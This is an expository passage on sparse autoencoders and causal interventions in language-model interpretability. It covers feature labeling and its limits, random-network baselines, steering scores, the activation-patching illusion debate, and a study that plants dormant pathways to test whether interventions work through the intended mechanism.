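Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short label fits them. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations h of one layer of a larger model. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list of numbers, a, most of which are zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h from the list:

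a = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training sets the numbers in W and b, and f is a simple function that turns negative values into zeros. Each number in a is the activation of one feature. Each feature also has a decoder direction, a column of W_dec, which the decoder adds to the rebuilt activations in proportion to the feature's activation. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

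loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies this version to a network trained on recordings of neurons.

Neither term depends on what the larger model does with h. In the earlier example, a layer has two units, x₁ = s + z and x₂ = s − z, and the next layer uses only their sum. An error of 1 in s shifts both units by 1, for a reconstruction error of 2. An error of 1 in z shifts one unit by 1 and the other by −1, which also gives a reconstruction error of 2. Training therefore favors a feature for z as much as one for s, although z has no effect on the output.

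Researchers label features much as Bills and colleagues labeled neurons. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), a language model reads passages in which the words that most activated a feature are marked, and writes a description of the feature. It then picks which unmarked passages it expects to activate the feature, and the score is how often the model is right. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices in the labeling procedure account for most of the variation in such scores. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) adds that broad labels can score well even when they are inaccurate.

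### Two features with the same label

Suppose an autoencoder finds two features, P and Q, that both activate on mentions of Paris. They have the same label, and in one sentence both have an activation of 4. The model gives every possible next word a score, and we want to know how much each feature contributes to the score of "France."

Let d be a feature's decoder direction and g the gradient of the score, which gives the rate at which the score rises as each number in the layer increases. The product d · g is then the change in the score per unit of the feature. Say it is 0.02 for P and 0.5 for Q. To first order, meaning that this rate stays constant, each feature contributes

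a × (d · g)

which is 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 for P and 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 for Q.

If "France" had a probability of 50 percent and the scores of other words stayed the same, removing P would lower that probability to 48 percent, while removing Q would lower it to 12 percent. A labeling procedure that uses only activations cannot detect this difference.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses the same first-order effect, averaged over many prompts, to compare how researchers find features with how they use them. It describes the mismatch as "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional." A feature that ranks higher in the observational search need not have a larger effect when someone changes it. The first-order effect is an approximation, since the gradient may change as the feature changes. Averaging can also hide effects on individual prompts, since a feature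 that raises a score by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest has an average effect of zero.

### Labels in networks that have learned nothing

If high label scores are evidence of what a model has learned, a model that has learned nothing should get low scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained parameters with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting models' activations, and had a language model label and score 100 features from each autoencoder.

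In many settings the scores were similar to those for the trained models. The scores overlapped for the largest model, but among smaller models the trained versions scored higher. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the researchers fed the network fresh noise for every token, so that a repeated word had a different input each time.

The labels for features in the random networks are correct, because a random network still passes along information about which word it has just read, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe and predict. In the later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their scores with those from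 a randomized network.

Removing a feature from a random network would usually change its output, because the later layers still compute with whatever they receive, but the output would be useless with or without the feature. A label can therefore predict a feature's activation, and an intervention can show that the feature affects the output, even if the feature contributes to nothing the model does well. This is why Baker and colleagues added purpose to their requirements for representation.

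### What activates a feature and what it does

Researchers can also label a feature by its effects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared the usual labels with labels from two other methods. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the model's final set of weights to find the words the direction would favor if it went straight to the output. The second, unlike the first, intervenes on the model by amplifying the feature while the model reads random texts, then lists the words whose scores change most. A language model turns either list into a description.

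They tested every label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should activate the feature and sentences that should not, and the label passed if the first group activated the feature more. For the output test, they steered the model by holding a feature at a high value while the model wrote. A judge then saw three sets of texts, one from steering the labeled feature and two from steering random features, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

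The usual labels generally did better on the input test and the output-based labels on the output test, often by wide margins. Combinations of all three kinds did best overall. One feature was active mainly in sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it made the model write about war. Neither topic fully describes the feature, because it seems to promote "war" in contexts such as trade wars and bidding wars.

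Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features:

| Relation between the input-based and output-based descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output-based one is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

They included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the table probably overstates how well the two agree across all features.

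The same study shows how much an input-based label depends on the texts a researcher uses. Some features seem dead because no text in the collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output-based descriptions to write new texts for such features, and activated 62 percent of those they tried in one part of the model and 9 percent in another. Often one word after the opening marker was enough to activate the feature.

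Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, asked which features are useful for controlling a model. They gave each feature two scores, both based on a list of the words that the feature's direction favors according to the final weights. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating words that are on the list. The output score measures how much more likely the model is to produce a word from the list when the researchers amplify the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience."

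One feature in Google's Gemma-2 model responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of nearly zero. Amplifying it moderately did not make the model write about anything related to "primary." Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school," as if it had just read "primary." Another feature, which promoted the word "hair," had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The model wrote fluent sentences about a girl's hair when this feature was amplified by the right amount.

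Few of the 6,800 features in the study had both high input scores and high output scores. Input scores were high in the early layers, and output scores were high in the later ones. Both were low in the middle layers, but the features there may still be important. Their effects may depend on later calculations that a list of favored words does not capture.

Arad and colleagues report that steering improves two- to threefold when they discard features with low output scores. That comparison is with results from AxBench, an earlier benchmark. When they repeated the benchmark without discarding any features, their own results were already better than the earlier ones:

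| Layer of Gemma-2 9B | Earlier AxBench result | Repeated, all features | Repeated, low output scores discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

The selection itself therefore improved steering by a factor of about 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. Prompting the model to include the concept scored about 1.07. The output score predicts steering, as expected, because calculating it already involves steering the model once. This makes the score a sensible way to select features and supports Jones and Kording's view that a claim about effects needs evidence from interventions.

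### How researchers worded their claims in 2026

By 2026 many researchers working with these features were drawing Brette's distinction without mentioning neuroscience. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, sets separate standards of evidence for a feature's description and for its role in the model. Examples that activate a feature can support a description, preferably alongside difficult counterexamples. A claim about the feature's role requires a targeted intervention that has the predicted effect. Under the survey's standards, even this supports only "a causal claim about the manipulation", and using it to explain the unmodified model requires more evidence.

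One reason is practical. An autoencoder never rebuilds h perfectly, so if researchers remove a feature and feed the rebuilt activations back into the model, they also remove everything the autoencoder missed. Suppose a word's score is 10.0 in the intact model, 9.0 when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones, and 8.8 when the feature is gone as well. The total drop is 1.2, but the feature accounts for only 0.2 of it. The survey recommends edits that keep the reconstruction error in place, which means changing h only by the difference the feature makes:

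h′ = h + W_dec (a′ − a)

where a′ is the list of feature activations after the edit.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used artificial data in which the true features were known. It called even a perfect match between an autoencoder's directions and those features "still a correlational claim," because the encoder might not activate a feature when the property was present. Its tests also showed that an intervention can miss a real effect. In one, a direction matched a true feature but pointed the opposite way, so adding it pushed the output below zero, where the network cuts values off, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0.

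Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested how predictable the effects of features are by removing the same feature in many contexts and comparing the resulting changes in the model's word scores. Few features changed the scores in one consistent direction. Features tied to fixed information, such as facts, had more orderly effects than those tied to operations that depend on context. Hoang warns that features with clear descriptions "may have weak or unexpected causal effects." A label such as "mentions of Paris" might therefore accurately describe what activates a feature even though no single phrase describes what the feature does.

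*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behavior was not the best way to steer a model toward it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how much amplification a feature would need from a sparse autoencoder's weights alone. The number and closeness of neighboring decoder directions helped predict this, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value, but the method worked less well in deep layers. Such predictions could save researchers time, though they would still have to steer the features to check them.

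### The defense from interventions

People who study features can answer that this criticism applies only to those who stop at labels. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that researchers who use sparse autoencoders often treat interventions as the "final judge" of whether a feature is meaningful. For example, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) amplified a feature and steered a model toward talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. This is evidence of the feature's causal effect, which a tuning curve alone could not provide. Researchers can also intervene far more precisely on a network than on a brain.

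Steering experiments are good evidence for claims about control. If amplifying a feature reliably makes a model write about a bridge, the feature's direction can cause that behavior, whatever its label. But this doesn't show that the model normally uses the feature that way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that removing a feature shows its necessity only for the conditions tested, and that adding one can produce the behavior without the earlier steps that would normally activate the feature. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further, arguing that causal interpretations based on steering often cannot be falsified, since the effects vary between inputs and may disappear on new kinds of data.

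Interventions can also put a network into a state it never normally enters. Suppose that for a class of inputs, the values of two units always lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0), and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur. A researcher who combines the first unit's value from (1, 0) with the second's from (0, 1) gets (1, 1), which never occurs for those inputs because it is 1.41 from (0, 0). Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention, including using activations reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder, moved real models away from their natural states. Some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

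Such a shift is harmless if it does not affect what the later layers compute. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that the network does not use on ordinary inputs. The intervention may then produce exactly the result the researcher expected, but through that pathway rather than the mechanism the researcher had in mind.

### A dormant pathway in three units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which this happens. It takes a number x, sets three hidden units to

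h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and calculates the output as

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

so the output always equals the input. The first unit varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal.

The researchers then used activation patching, which copies part of a network's activity from one input to another. Suppose the input is 1 and we copy from a run with the input 5. Copying h₃ changes the output to 5, as it should. We can also copy along the direction in which h₁ and h₂ rise together. Their sum is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so patching adds 2 to each. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the variation in h₁, which normally has no effect on the output, to switch on h₂, which is normally inactive.

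Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In the prompt, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model has to name that person. It finds the right answer, "Mary," partly from the order of the names. The researchers searched one layer for the most effective direction to patch, and patching the one they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47 percent. Yet patching the entire layer slightly increased that preference. When they left out the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 14 percent. Patching a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, reversed the preference on average, and nearly all of that effect remained in the same check. Makelov and colleagues therefore want evidence beyond patching's effect on the answer, though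 they do not reject the method.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks represent things. They argue that h₃, the unit that actually carries the signal, would also fail the check. They calculate that without the part of h₃'s direction that the output ignores, the patched output would be only 1.8 instead of 5.

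They get their figure only because they keep the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Scaling it back to length 1, as patching along a direction requires, gives an output of 5, and h₃ passes the check. But the misleading direction passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The toy network is therefore a poor test of the check. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that rotating its hidden units would swap the roles of the genuine and misleading directions.

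The evidence from GPT-2 is better, though Wu and colleagues dispute it too. The suspicious patch made the model choose the other name in only 4 percent of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. In other work they routinely saw much higher success rates, such as about 85 percent. Makelov and colleagues answer that several parts of a network may share a signal, so a part that consistently shifts the preference halfway is important. Patching the whole layer, which puts it in the state it actually has when the model processes the other sentence, did not weaken the model's preference. This result seems more telling than either argument. Two real signals within the layer might cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in as many layers as their results would require.

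### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

Measuring how often interventions mislead requires knowing which successes are genuine. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made it possible to check this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. Each planted unit in these pathways has a threshold just above the highest input it receives on the test prompts. If that input never exceeds 6, for instance, the threshold might be 6.5. The unit stays inactive on every test prompt, so the model behaves as before, but an intervention that pushes the input to 8 activates it. Liu and Chen then switched the planted units off and repeated the intervention to see whether its success had depended on them.

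They ran 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she." The usual measures of how far an intervention moves the model from its natural states didn't identify the misleading interventions, and on the pronoun task two of these measures did worse than chance. Searches for the most effective direction were especially prone to the error. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways worked by pushing individual units outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of the successful directions relied mainly on those pathways.

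Liu and Chen's own test instead restricts each unit in the later layers to its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. This worked well when the hidden pathway drove single units out of their normal range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the test became unreliable in the larger models, and a refined version only partly solved the problem.

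In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did in one version of the "is" or "are" task. Liu and Chen had barred that search from using the direction that carries the information, so the 30 percent figure does not estimate how often ordinary experiments go wrong. The low figure for GPT-2 and Pythia is reassuring, but it may be too low, because the test can miss hidden pathways in which no single unit leaves its normal range.
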